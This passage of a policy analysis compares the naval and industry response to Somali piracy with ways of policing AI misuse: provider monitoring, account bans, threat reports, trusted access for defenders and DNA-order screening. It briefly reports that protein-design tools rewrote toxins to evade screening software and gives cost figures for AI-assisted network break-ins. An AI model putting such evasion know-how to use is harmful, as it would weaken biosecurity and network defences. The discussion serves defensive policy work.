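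The navies could not escort every merchant ship. *UKMTO Transit Corridor* (Konrad, 2008) reproduces a notice in which Rear Admiral Philip Jones, Atalanta's first commander, wrote that doing so would take more than fifty warships and that convoys made the ships outside them more vulnerable. Jones instead asked merchant ships to sail in groups of similar speed, which his staff timed to pass through the most dangerous waters when pirates were least likely to attack. A group would not always have a warship with it, but the crew of every warship in the gulf would know where it was.

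*Group Transits & National Convoys*, published by the centre's successor, MSCIO, still lists group speeds of 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 knots. If the most dangerous stretch began 200 miles into the corridor, a 10-knot group would take 20 hours to reach it and an 18-knot group about 11, so the slower group would have to leave about nine hours earlier to arrive at the same time.

Ships that wanted a closer escort could join a national convoy. Intercargo, an association of shipowners, lists China, India, South Korea, Japan and Russia as providing them. Other warships spread out along the route, each covering a stretch of water called a patrol box. *Sailing Into the Storm* (2010), from the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, reports seven patrol areas in the Gulf of Aden and off eastern Somalia. The navies also agreed on a common system of map references, so a Japanese aircrew and an Italian captain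 could describe a location in the same way.

GAO found that pirates could board and take over a ship in less than 20 minutes. In 20 minutes, a warship sailing at 30 knots covers ten nautical miles, and a helicopter flying at 120 knots covers forty. Seven evenly spaced warships with helicopters already in the air could therefore reach any point in the corridor in time, while 25 warships would be needed without helicopters. Real responses were slower, because crews needed time to launch and some contributing countries could not always supply a helicopter. Merchant crews that could delay a boarding gave the patrols more time to reach them.

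The same calculation shows why nobody could extend the system to the whole Indian Ocean as the pirates moved out into it. GAO cites a US Navy estimate that matching the Gulf of Aden's coverage across the ocean would take 1,000 ships with helicopters. Patrol aircraft could search far more water than ships, but in 2010 Atalanta did not have the three aircraft it needed for one full flight a day over the gulf alone.

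Early results inside the corridor looked very good. Lee Willett, a naval analyst, told the Lords inquiry in January 2010 that pirates had attacked only two ships there since it was set up. GAO's figures imply more than 100 attacks in the Gulf of Aden during 2009, so he may have meant successful attacks. Willett added that a quarter of ships did not use the corridor, and that these made up a high proportion of those attacked. That suggests the corridor helped, but the comparison is imperfect because many of the ships outside it belonged to small firms with one or two vessels, which may have been poorly prepared in other ways.

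The corridor still exists. In 2017 the Combined Maritime Forces added a route through the strait at the mouth of the Red Sea, after attacks on ships there and in the gulf. Their *Guidance on Maritime Security Transit Corridor* (2017) gave the same reason as before, that the ocean was so large that naval forces had to be used efficiently. Atalanta now runs no convoys in the corridor and refers ships to the countries that do.

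### How rival navies worked together

In December 2008 the EU, NATO and the Combined Maritime Forces set up Shared Awareness and Deconfliction (SHADE). Deconfliction means keeping forces out of one another's way. China, India, Japan and Russia soon joined, and by September 2009 the monthly meeting in Bahrain drew 26 countries and representatives of the shipping industry, according to EU NAVFOR (2009).

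SHADE could not give orders. Officers used its meetings to share their plans, compare information about the pirates and settle practical matters such as the corridor's design. Within months, the meetings led to cooperation at sea. On 24 July 2009 an Italian warship from Atalanta, a Turkish one from the NATO force and an Indian one under national command worked together to deter a possible attack. In August a Japanese patrol aircraft helped EU ships stop and disarm a suspected pirate skiff.

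Convoys took longer to coordinate. Several countries could each send one on the same morning, leaving later ships to wait days for the next. In early 2012 China, India and Japan agreed to coordinate their escorts, and South Korea joined them by June. *Can SHADE success story be applied to Southeast Asia?* (2016), from the Indian think tank ORF, explains that the countries took turns as "reference nation" for three months at a time. The others planned around that country's timetable, so no country had to accept a permanent leader.

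Warships needed to be able to contact each other immediately between meetings. Pirates could listen to open radio, and a British ship could not share its secure equipment with a Chinese one. Atalanta's staff therefore created Mercury, an online chat service with daily updates and shared alerts for everyone engaged in counter-piracy. It was secure enough to keep pirates out, and navies could use it without revealing their own codes.

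National rivalries persisted under the system. ORF notes that navies kept their rules for using force secret, which made it hard to predict what another ship would do with a tip. Some captains also preferred to catch pirates themselves rather than pass on information, and a report of a skiff is worthless a few hours later. Iran's navy took part too, but a speaker in a House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, 2013) said cooperation with it "has not been so great".

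Senior officers lost interest in SHADE when the hijackings stopped. Christian Bueger, who attended the later meetings, writes in RUSI's *Coordinating and Deconflicting Naval Operations in the Western Indian Ocean* that fewer and more junior people came and that SHADE had little impact at sea. Like the Contact Group, it kept meeting and took up smuggling and illegal fishing. Mercury proved more durable and still connected the Western navies with those of China and Russia in early 2024.

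### Percy's four reasons, applied to AI

Military planners usually try to reduce friction between allies by putting them under one commander. Percy was struck that the navies off Somalia did well without one, and she gives four reasons why.

She calls piracy a "Goldilocks problem", serious enough to attract attention but not so serious that governments tried to manage every detail from home. Even at the peak, pirates attacked fewer than one in a hundred ships passing through. AI-assisted fraud may be similar, since it costs many countries money without threatening any of them. The most capable models are different, because governments and companies treat them as a source of national power. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the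 training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Governments that see AI this way are unlikely to let junior officials talk freely with their counterparts in Beijing or Washington.

At an AI company, an analyst who removes abusive accounts is somewhat like a ship's captain, and head office is like the national capital. Head office will probably let the analyst warn a rival company about a ring of scammers without asking first, but it will want to approve any message that reveals a weakness in an unreleased model.

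Percy's next reason is that piracy happens on the high seas, which belong to no state and are too large for any one navy to patrol. A hosted model belongs to a company that can police it alone, so companies need one another less than the navies did, and mainly when an offender uses several services. The difference is greater for governments, because someone misusing a model is always in some country's territory, and other countries' police cannot simply go in and arrest him.

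Law also helped the navies. Treaties define piracy and allow any state to seize a pirate ship on the high seas, so governments did not have to negotiate the basic rules first. Most countries outlaw fraud and hacking, but no treaty defines AI misuse, and in practice each provider defines it in its own terms of use. In his essay, Amodei calls for mandatory testing by government agencies or bodies they license, and for a power to block the training or deployment of models whose safeguards have not kept up with their abilities. He was still asking for such laws in late 2026, which shows how much of the legal framework was missing. Any navy could also decline to take part in a particular action, and AI companies have a similar freedom because they can ignore a rival's warning.

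Finally, navies resemble one another. They developed from British and then American models, work in the same environment and trust captains to make decisions far from home. Sailors also have an old custom of helping any vessel in distress. The people who fight abuse at AI companies do similar work with similar tools, and many have worked for more than one of the companies. But they have no comparable duty to help a competitor, and a competitor's public embarrassment may even bring their own company customers. The difficulty for government cyber agencies is that they know one another's methods well partly from breaking into one another's networks.

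Given Percy's reasons, a platform like Mercury looks feasible for companies' abuse teams to use against routine crime. One connecting rival governments would probably have to start with something narrow, such as fraud against ordinary people.

### Policing a hosted model

In terms of the transfer test, the corridor acted on a place. It depended on geography sending ships through one gulf and on pirates having to cross open water to reach them. A hosted model is also a place, in the sense that people have to go through the provider to use it. The provider is what criminologists call a place manager, someone who runs a location and can set rules there, such as a landlord or a car-park attendant.

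| Task | Transit corridor | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing who is there | Voluntary registration, which about a quarter of ships skipped | An account for most uses, an identity document for some |
| Watching | Noon reports, patrol aircraft, lookouts | Records and automatic screening of requests |
| Stepping in | A warship or helicopter, if one was near enough | Refusing a request or suspending an account |
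| Warning others | Mercury, in real time | Private warnings and published threat reports |

The merchant ships in the corridor were the likely victims, and the pirates came from outside. On a hosted AI model, the offender is a customer, and his victims may never have heard of the service. A hosted model is therefore more like the beaches where the pirates launched their skiffs than the shipping lane. The coalition could do little on those beaches. GAO found little or no progress on American plans to dismantle pirate bases ashore, partly because the president had not authorised it. A model provider can act at the equivalent point, but it has no one like the merchant captain who calls for help when he sees pirates raising a ladder.

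Providers rely instead on logs of what users ask and what the model answers, and on automatic filters that flag requests that look harmful. In 2025 OpenAI by default kept software developers' logs for up to 30 days. Approved customers could arrange for it to keep none, which suits a hospital but leaves the provider with fewer records to review.

A case that Anthropic described in November 2025 shows how this can work. In mid-September the company noticed suspicious use of its coding tool, which it traced to a Chinese state-sponsored group trying to break into about thirty organisations. Over the next ten days it mapped the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, and told the affected organisations and the authorities. The group succeeded in a few cases. Ten days is much longer than the 20 minutes that pirates needed, and some of the damage was done before the bans. But the company had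 a detailed record of what the intruders had tried, whereas a navy that stopped a skiff often found only men who said they were fishermen.

Suspending an account works poorly if the offender can open another in a minute. Identity checks make that harder. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its advanced models through its API. Such checks exclude people without accepted papers and deter some who have good reasons for anonymity, such as a journalist investigating a dangerous group.

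Anthropic and OpenAI also publish threat reports on misuse. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites Anthropic's September 2026 report when it lists cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the risks of AI. The reports help other defenders learn an offender's habits, but each company chooses which cases to describe and publishes them after the event. They are more like SHADE briefings than Mercury alerts.

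Jones told the Lords that pirates were hard to recognise before they acted: "A pirate is only a pirate when he is committing an act of piracy." The same man might smuggle migrants overnight, fish in the morning and attack a ship in the afternoon. The navies looked for ladders, weapons and more fuel than a fisherman needs, and Atalanta sought to prosecute only people caught in the act. Requests to an AI model are often just as ambiguous. Someone who asks for help finding weaknesses in a network may be an intruder or a tester hired by the network's owner.

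When offenders are rare, even an accurate filter can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a service has 10 million users, 1,000 of whom are planning a break-in, and its filter catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of the others. It flags 900 offenders and about 10,000 innocent people, so more than nine in ten of those flagged are innocent. Banning them all would be unjust and bad for business. A provider can do less harm by refusing the single request, having a person review the account before closing it, or giving wider access to security professionals who verify their identity.

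Monitoring can also compromise privacy. Merchant ships that registered for the corridor disclosed their route and speed, but people tell AI models about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles. Once a company has stored those conversations, others may want them. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because newspapers suing it over copyright wanted them as evidence.

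On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic was suspending the general release of new frontier models, the most capable of their time, until its filters against misuse improved. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the aim as letting safety and security measures keep pace with development. Anthropic separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) links this delay to stronger safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and quotes Amodei as saying that he might extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

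The navies could advise ships to wait for a group, but they had no comparable power to keep world trade in port until they had enough warships. Anthropic's pause still leaves its existing models on sale, and it binds nobody else. Mowshowitz's commentary on the announcement, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), reports that OpenAI also wants to pace development, but that does not mean it would hold back a finished product while a competitor sells one. The pause seems to have cost Anthropic little at first, since its shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

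Little of this policing affects a banned user who switches to an open-weight model on his own machine. Companies that rent out computers or host such models can still keep logs and close accounts. The developer can act only before release, by holding back the weights.

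## How ships protected themselves

Most ships that pirates attacked had no warship nearby, so their crews had to hold the pirates off until help came or the pirates gave up. Shipping associations collected advice on how to do this in a short guide called Best Management Practices.

### What the guidance asked for

Noakes, security chief of the shipping association BIMCO, writes in his article *Best Management Practices* that the industry had enough material of its own to finish a first edition of its guidance in time for the Contact Group's opening meeting in January 2009. Eleven organisations backed the version that governments discussed that February, *Best Management Practices to Deter Piracy in the Gulf of Aden* (2009). Most represented shipowners, three represented insurers, and the International Maritime Bureau also took part.

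The guide compared ships that pirates had captured with ships that got away. Captured ships tended to be slow, low in the water and poorly prepared, with crews that were visibly not keeping watch and reacted late. Pirates had not captured any ship sailing at 15 knots or more, and they usually gave up if they could not board within 30 to 45 minutes. The guide therefore advised owners to register the voyage with the navies, and ships not calling in East Africa to stay more than 600 nautical miles from the Somali coast. It advised captains to post extra lookouts, pull up ladders, rig fire hoses and razor wire, and make small zigzags at full speed if skiffs approached. It also listed whom to telephone in an attack, and in what order.

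The Contact Group's *Report of Working Group 3* (2009) records that some government delegates wanted captains to have a single number to call. The group kept the existing arrangement because it was working. It also noted that most ships in the region already followed the practices, and saw its main task as reaching the rest.

The associations revised the guide as the pirates changed their methods. A second edition came out in August 2009, before the monsoon ended and the pirates could put to sea again, according to Maritime Professional's *Updated Best Management Practices Re Piracy* (2009). The third, in 2010, extended the high-risk area to the waters bounded by Suez, the latitude of southern Tanzania and the longitude of India's southern tip (West P&I, *Piracy Update*, 2010). The *Best Management Practices 3 Distribution Plan* (2010) relied on people every ship already meets, including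 port agents, fuel suppliers and seafarers' missions, to get the guide to crews. It also called for translations into Tagalog, Mandarin, Russian and Swahili.

The fourth edition, Witherby Publishing Group's *Best Management Practices for Protection against Somalia Based Piracy* (2011), reduced the advice to three requirements: register with the EU's centre, report daily to the British office in Dubai, and protect the ship. By then the speed that seemed safe had risen to 18 knots, though this is not strictly comparable with the 2009 figure, which referred to captures rather than boardings. The guide warned that pirates might learn to board even faster ships.

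Most of the protective measures made it harder for pirates to climb aboard. Crews were advised to hang coils of razor wire over the side, so that a ladder had nothing to hook on to, and to fix hoses in place in advance, because a sailor aiming one by hand would be exposed to gunfire. Other suggestions were to set up dummies as extra lookouts and to post signs in Somali warning of an electric fence, even on ships without one.

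If pirates got aboard anyway, the crew could lock themselves in a strongroom called a citadel. The pirates then had no hostages, and they could not sail the ship to Somalia if the crew had shut down the engines. Naval forces would consider storming the ship only if every member of the crew was inside, the citadel had its own two-way communications, and the pirates could not use the engines. Even when a crew met all these conditions, the navies did not promise to come.

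A fifth edition replaced the 2011 guide in 2018, and in March 2025 seven shipping associations merged it with their guide for west Africa (Larsen, 2025, *New security guidance for the shipping industry*). The result, BIMCO's *BMP Maritime Security* (2026), applies worldwide and arranges the old measures in layers, starting with barriers at the rail, then locked doors and barred windows, then a citadel with supplies for three to five days. It also covers missiles, sea mines and drones, but has much less to offer against them. According to the guide, a ship's crew has no way to stop a drone attack, and its main advice on missiles is to avoid the area. Razor wire helps against attackers who need to board, but not against those who only want to damage the ship.

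### Why owners followed it

No law required most owners to follow the guide. The International Maritime Organization's May 2011 resolution, *Implementation of Best Management Practice Guidance*, strongly urged everyone concerned to apply the measures but only invited governments to encourage their own ships to do so. Even so, One Earth Future Foundation's *The Economic Cost of Somali Piracy, 2012* (2013) put compliance at about 80 percent.

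Much of the advice, such as registering, reporting and drilling the crew, took time but hardly any money. A warning sign cost $4.50. Razor wire cost about $8,000 a set, and One Earth assumed a ship needed two sets a year. Sailing at full speed was more expensive. In 2012, extra fuel and private security together made up more than half of the global cost of piracy, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Cost of Combating Somali Piracy Declines as Number of Attacks Reduced*.

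Capture cost an owner much more. The Lowy Institute's *Pirates and privateers* (2012) gives an average ransom of $4.58 million and an average captivity of 158 days. One Earth calculated that a bulk carrier could lose $3.15 million in hire over six months, on top of fees for negotiators and lawyers. Insurers also gave owners reasons to protect their ships.

Each ship that put up wire also made nearby ships without it more attractive targets, which gave their owners a stronger reason to put up wire too. *Behind the Demise of Somali Pirates* (Ronalds-Hannon, 2013) quotes Timo Lange, a spokesman for the EU naval force, as saying that pirates who met a little resistance would "just look for easier prey".

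The owners who fell behind on protection were often poor, and their crews suffered most. Pirates held the bulk carrier Orna for 674 days before a ransom of $600,000 arrived, and then released only 13 of its 19 sailors. They held the container ship Albedo for 20 months, took $1.2 million and kept 15 of the 22 people aboard. One Earth links such long captivities to poorer owners who may have lacked insurance. Owners who could not raise a ransom had probably spent little on protection too.

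### How armed guards became normal

Shipping associations opposed armed guards at first. The first edition of the guide advised against them because guns might provoke pirates into shooting, injure the crew and create legal trouble in every port. Many companies hired guards anyway. The Lowy study found that the industry changed its position in May 2011, once its associations accepted that this was happening.

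Governments were catching up with what companies were doing. A ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, decides whether it may carry armed guards, and most flag states had banned them. Britain began to reconsider its ban in May 2011 and lifted it five months later. In November American diplomats received talking points in favour of guards, and ten other major shipping states changed their rules. The International Maritime Organization was more hesitant. In May it issued advice for flag states that chose to allow guards but said it did not mean to endorse or institutionalise them, according to Cruise Industry News' *IMO Briefing MSC 89 Roundup* (2011).

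Estimates of how many ships carried guards vary because only some owners declared them. About 26 percent of ships in the Gulf of Aden declared guards in 2012, though the true share might have been half, according to the Lowy study. Small Arms Survey's *Stockpiles at Sea* (2015) estimates roughly 35 to 40 percent around 2013. In early 2013, a four-man team usually cost about $45,000, according to Welch's *Fighting Maritime Piracy*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Pirates had not yet captured a ship with armed guards.

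*Calculating the Cost of Piracy* reports that spending on guards rose from $530 million in 2011 to $1.34 billion in 2012, but much of the increase came from a new method of counting voyages, which raised One Earth's yearly estimate from 42,450 to 66,612. If half the voyages carried guards at $40,250 a team, the middle of One Earth's price range, the new count gives $1.34 billion and the old one about $850 million.

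For the average ship, guards cost more than the expected loss from piracy. The EU naval force counted 25 captures in 2011, or about one for every 1,700 voyages on One Earth's original count. If a capture cost the owner's side $9.2 million (the average ransom plus an equal sum in other losses, the cautious ratio One Earth used), the expected loss per voyage was about $5,400, an eighth of the price of a team. Even if other losses were five times the ransom, as some in the industry believed, the expected loss was only about $16,000. But many ships were already protected that year, and a slow, low tanker ran a much higher risk than the average ship. Companies also hired guards because they did not want their crews tortured, and because some insurers would not cover ransom for ships without them.

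Guards could even save money, because a ship with an armed team could sail more slowly, and on some routes the fuel saved paid for the guards. The guide advised against this trade-off and supported guards only in addition to speed, wire and lookouts.

### Rules for the guards, and the people they killed

By 2012 more than 140 companies offered armed protection in the Indian Ocean, most of them less than two years old. Many ports would not let them bring weapons ashore, so some companies kept their guns on ships in international waters. There were up to 18 of these floating armouries. Other teams bought rifles illegally in African towns for about $200 each and threw them overboard at the end of the voyage, because carrying a weapon legally cost about $1,000.

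Rules for armed guards followed, but Small Arms Survey (2012) found that countries' schemes for putting guards on ships varied a good deal, and that some countries rented out government-owned firearms. BIMCO and its partners now advise owners to hire only companies certified to ISO 28007, an international standard for maritime security firms. The owner also needs a letter from the flag state allowing guards, and letters from its insurers confirming that the guards do not affect its cover. The guards must agree to rules that let them escalate force only in steps and only as far as necessary. The captain stays in charge, and the crew may not handle the guns.

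These rules mainly reassured owners, insurers and flag states. Fishermen in the same waters had no say in them, although they were the most likely to be mistaken for pirates. The 2011 guide advised captains to be suspicious of small boats that followed them for unusually long or carried more weapons than was normal in the area. Judging what is normal on a coast where some fishermen are armed takes local knowledge that a guard from Britain or Italy may not have.

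In February 2012 Italian marines on the oil tanker Enrica Lexie shot dead two Indian fishermen off India's south-west coast after mistaking them for pirates. India arrested two of the marines for murder, which damaged its relations with Italy for years. In 2020 an international tribunal ruled that the marines had immunity from trial in India because they had been acting as officials of the Italian state. It also ruled that Italy owed compensation. India closed the case in 2021 after Italy paid 100 million rupees, about $1.4 million.

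The marines were serving members of a navy, the kind of guard that the 2011 guide had recommended, so better vetting of private firms would not have prevented these deaths. The marines' status as soldiers also turned the shooting into a dispute between two governments.

### What an investor could expect

To damage the pirates' business, ship protection only had to make the average expedition lose money, not stop every attack. The figures below describe a group of investors who share the cost of one expedition.

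| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the expedition | $30,000 | World Bank interviews |
| Ransom | $4 million | World Bank average for 2012, rounded |
| Investors' share | 30 percent, or $1.2 million | World Bank |
| Chance that an attack captures the ship | 14 percent | EU naval force, 25 of 176 attacks in 2011 |
| Chance that an expedition finds a ship to attack | 20 percent | Assumption |

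An expedition with these odds captures a ship 2.8 percent of the time (14 percent of 20 percent). On average it brings the investors 2.8 percent of $1.2 million, or $33,600, which leaves a profit of $3,600 after costs.

If wire, speed and guards deter pirates from so many ships that only one expedition in ten finds a suitable target, the chance of a capture falls to 1.4 percent, the average return falls to $16,800, and the investors lose $13,200 per expedition. They break even at 2.5 percent, or one capture in forty expeditions. Doubling the cost of an expedition at the original odds would hurt them more than halving its chances, with an average loss of $26,400.

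The EU's counts suggest that pirates attacked fewer ships but captured about the same share of those they attacked. In 2012 the EU recorded 36 attacks and five captures, which is again 14 percent. One explanation is that pirates learned to leave protected ships alone, although naval patrols would also have reduced the number of attacks.

Small investors would have dropped out before the average return turned negative. If each expedition had a 2.8 percent chance of earning a ransom, someone who could afford to back only five would have an 87 percent chance of never seeing a ransom. A rich man who paid for everything himself could keep going for longer. If he kept 75 percent of the ransom, he would still make about $12,000 on the average expedition when the chance of earning one was 1.4 percent.

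The same calculation gives a very different result when attempts are cheap. Suppose an AI-assisted break-in costs $168, the median the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra model taking over the institute's hardest simulated company network. Suppose also, purely for comparison, that the chance of success is still 2.8 percent and the prize is still $1.2 million.

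| | Pirate investors | Cheap attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $30,000 | $168 |
| Average profit at a 2.8 percent chance | $3,600 | about $33,400 |
| Average profit at a 1.4 percent chance | loss of $13,200 | about $16,600 |
| Break-even chance | 1 in 40 | about 1 in 7,100 |

Halving the chance of success ruins the pirates, but the low-cost attacker still makes a good income. Defenders would have to cut his chances by a factor of about 200 to make him lose money.

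Real break-ins cost more than the test did, because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards and nobody was defending the network. A criminal must also negotiate with victims, launder the money and avoid arrest. Assuming, again, that these costs came to $5,000 per attempt, he would break even if about 1 in 230 attempts succeeded. Raising his costs elsewhere can therefore do as much as improving network security.

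When attempts take little effort, being a harder target than one's neighbours also gives less protection. Pirates with two skiffs had to choose a ship, so a fairly well-protected one could expect them to choose another. An attacker who can try a thousand networks at once does not have to choose, so a hospital gains little from being better protected than the hospital next door.

### Protecting targets from AI misuse

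Protecting the target has a clear advantage over policing a model because a patched network resists an intruder equally well whether he used a hosted model or an open-weight one. Protecting the target is therefore one of the few measures that pass the transfer test for both. It does not help the provider catch intruders, but it does not depend on the provider either.

On 27 August 2026 more than 100 companies published an open letter warning about AI-enabled attacks. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Visa and Mastercard (The Irish Times, *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing*, 2026). They warned that organisations had only months to prepare (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

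OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* sets out tasks for four groups. Every organisation should fix its most dangerous weaknesses first and restrict what each user and program may do. It should put other protections around any system it cannot repair without interrupting an essential service. Security companies should help operators of critical infrastructure install defences and check that they work. The signatories ask governments to coordinate the response, fund defence at essential services that lack staff or money, and impose consequences on attackers. AI companies should provide training, "significant funding" and access to their models.

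The letter contains no deadline, no sum of money and no specific promises. In this respect it is closer to the International Maritime Organization's resolution than to the shipping guide, which gave captains instructions on how to coil the wire and whom to telephone. Some of the vagueness is reasonable, since computer networks vary much more than cargo ships do, and detailed security checklists already exist. But the signatories could have named an amount or a date, and without either it will be hard to tell whether they did what they asked of themselves.

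Shipowners wrote their guide to save their own ships and crews, whereas several signatories of the letter sell the AI models and security products that they urge others to use. That does not make the advice wrong, but a water company would do well to ask which of the repairs it can make without buying anything.

A large bank already employs people to watch its network day and night, but a small hospital may have one technician and machines that run on software too old to update. Replacing those machines could cost more than the hospital's yearly technology budget. The signatories acknowledge this gap and ask others to help close it.

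Governments sometimes paid to protect ships that could not protect themselves. European countries put soldiers on ships carrying food aid or supplies for the African Union's peacekeepers in Somalia, covering about 72 voyages a year. One Earth estimated that this cost up to $19.7 million in 2012, less than 2 percent of military spending on counter-piracy that year. A comparable programme could lend security staff to water companies and rural hospitals. These far outnumber the aid ships, so governments would have to choose which to help first.

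**Early access for defenders.** Under trusted access, an AI company lets selected defenders use a model or abilities that it withholds from the public, so they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similarly powerful tools. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to organisations including Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. The model found thousands of unknown flaws in operating systems, browsers and other software, according to Digital Watch's *Project Glasswing unites tech firms for AI-driven cyber defence*.

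Such repairs have a benefit that razor wire did not. When a company fixes a flaw in an operating system, everyone who installs the update is safer, including hospitals that could never have found the flaw themselves. But publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so organisations that are slow to update may be in more danger for a while.

Deciding which defenders to admit is harder. The organisations that Digital Watch names are large and based in the United States. That makes sense if the aim is to repair widely used software, but it leaves a private company to decide who gets a head start. A European power grid or an Indian bank may have to wait. Admitting more organisations spreads the benefit, but it also adds accounts that an intruder could steal and employees who could misuse their access. The signatories of the August letter want governments to speed up the expansion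 of such programmes, with priority for suppliers of critical infrastructure.

The rules for armed guards suggest conditions for giving defenders a powerful hacking model. A ship's guards needed written permission, had limits on their use of force and answered to the captain. A defender could likewise need the network owner's consent, a record of everything the model does and a ban on attacking back. Intruders often work through computers they have taken over from other people, so a defender who strikes at the apparent source may damage an innocent clinic, much as the marines shot men who were only fishing. The AI company can enforce these conditions because it hosts the model and can withdraw access if a defender breaks them. Once an open-weight model of similar strength appears, the conditions and the defenders' head start will matter little.

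**Screening DNA orders.** Someone trying to make a biological weapon may need DNA that is hard to build by hand. Researchers usually order such DNA by sending a company the sequence. To screen an order, the company compares its sequence with those of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and checks who the customer is. Like ship protection, screening works even when the threat can't be stopped at its source, so it doesn't require any control over AI models. A novice may get instructions from an open-weight model that nobody can monitor, but still has to get the material.

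The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body founded in 2009, has a common screening procedure for its members, which by its own estimate account for about 80 percent of the world's capacity. About the same share of ships followed the shipping guide, but the remaining fifth matters far more in gene synthesis. A ship without razor wire mainly endangered its own crew, whereas a DNA company that does not screen can endanger the public by supplying a customer whom every other company has refused.

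AI can also help a customer get past the check. In 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that protein-design tools could rewrite known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The researchers told the software's makers, who updated it before the study was published. The updated software caught about 97 percent of the redesigned proteins most likely to work.

In 2024 the US government told laboratories that receive federal money to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders, and in May 2025 the White House ordered a revision of that policy. Such a rule can give foreign companies that want American customers a reason to screen, but it does little to stop an offender who spends his own money. Benchtop machines that make DNA leave another gap, because their owners do not have to order it from anyone. Manufacturers would have to build screening into the machines.

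## Insurers, premiums and ransoms

A shipowner who ignored the industry's protection guide still had to deal with insurers, who would pay much of the cost if pirates took the ship. Insurers could act as super controllers by charging more for badly protected vessels or refusing to cover them, but those in London were slower to do this than naval officers and members of Parliament wanted.

### How insurers put a price on a stretch of sea

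Ships usually carry two kinds of hull insurance. Hull and machinery cover pays for accidents. War-risk cover pays for damage from missiles, mines or terrorists, and typically from pirates, according to Argus Media's *War risk insurance and AWRP* (2026). Contracts differ over piracy, and London's Joint War Committee publishes wording that insurers can use to include it in the war-risk policy.

The Joint War Committee consists of underwriters from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and from insurance companies outside it. It keeps a list of dangerous waters, with advice from independent security consultants. Shipowners must tell their underwriters about voyages to these areas, according to the Lloyd's Market Association's *Joint War Committee*. Insurance Journal's *Growing Gulf of Aden Piracy Threat* (2008) reports that the committee added the Gulf of Aden in May 2008. The committee extended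 the area into the wider Indian Ocean at the start of 2011.

The Joint War Committee has no role in setting prices. Each underwriter negotiates with the owner's broker. The committee's *JWC Listed Areas* (2026), a circular that defines the areas by country and map coordinates, leaves even the use of the list up to the parties to each contract.

A listing therefore affects a shipowner only when their insurer acts on it. The Standard Club, an insurer that shipowners own jointly, told its members on 22 December 2008 that from 4 January they would have to declare voyages through the Gulf of Aden (*Additional Premium Areas*, 2008). Insurers still give about two weeks' notice. In The Swedish Club's *War Risk Insurance 2026* (2026), a notice dated 31 July changed the listed areas with effect from 13 August.

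The owner then pays an additional premium for a limited stay, usually a percentage of the ship's insured value. The percentage can change within days. Brokers quoted 0.15 to 0.2 percent for the Persian Gulf before the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in early 2026, and about 1 percent a week later. For a ship insured for $50 million, the premium rose from $75,000–$100,000 to about $500,000. Some insurers suspended cover.

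*Listed Area* (TT Club, 2026) shows that Somalia and the Gulf of Aden were still on the list in September 2026. The listing alone is weak evidence about piracy, because the same waters are within range of missiles from Yemen. Shipping associations dropped their own high-risk area at the beginning of 2023, when hijackings were rare, but the committee kept its listing.

War-risk policies did not always cover a ransom, so many owners also bought kidnap and ransom insurance. It paid the ransom up to a limit, along with the fees of negotiators and lawyers.

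### What owners paid

In November 2008 the extra war-risk premium for a voyage through the Gulf of Aden was about $20,000, compared with $500 a year earlier. *Economic Impact of Piracy in the Gulf of Aden on Global Trade*, a US government paper, takes these figures from the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List. They exclude ransom cover and any rebate for a voyage without a claim. *The hidden cost of piracy*, an article in Dry Cargo International, cites the reinsurer Munich Re as saying that ransom cover rose tenfold between 2008 and 2009. It also reports a claim by Indian shipowners that their war-risk premium had risen from $500 to $150,000 a voyage.

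A claim of that size probably describes an expensive ship or a price before discounts. One Earth used a base rate of 0.10 percent of the ship's value after talking to people in the industry. Discounts then reduced it considerably. For a tanker worth $41 million in 2012, One Earth calculated these premiums:

| Terms | War-risk premium for one transit |
|---|---|
| Base rate | $41,000 |
| With a 50 percent no-claims bonus | $20,500 |
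| With the bonus and ransom cover | $10,250 |
| With the bonus, ransom cover and armed guards | $6,150 |

Ransom cover for such a tanker cost about $12,500, but buying it cut the war-risk premium by $10,250, so the net price was $2,250. War-risk insurers presumably gave the discount because another insurer would pay the ransom.

One Earth estimated that owners spent $634.9 million on both kinds of cover in 2011 and $550.7 million in 2012. The 2012 figure is uncertain because the two tables behind it add up to $582.5 million. Spending fell on either figure, and One Earth attributes the fall mainly to discounts for ships with guards.

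In 2011, insurers collected about $640 million in premiums, while pirates received about $160 million in ransoms. Even if insurers had paid all of those ransoms and as much again in other costs, their claims would have been half their premiums. In a 2012 Lloyd's List survey, 53 percent of respondents thought the insurance industry was profiteering, and 24 percent disagreed. A wide margin in one year does not prove profiteering, because insurers also have to pay brokers and staff and hold money for a much worse year.

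### Whether insurers rewarded protection

In January 2010 Rear Admiral Peter Hudson, who commanded Operation Atalanta, told the House of Lords European Union Committee that he regretted how little progress the navies had made in persuading insurers to offer discounts to ships that followed the industry's advice. Underwriters who gave evidence supported the advice but said competition law allowed them only to recommend it.

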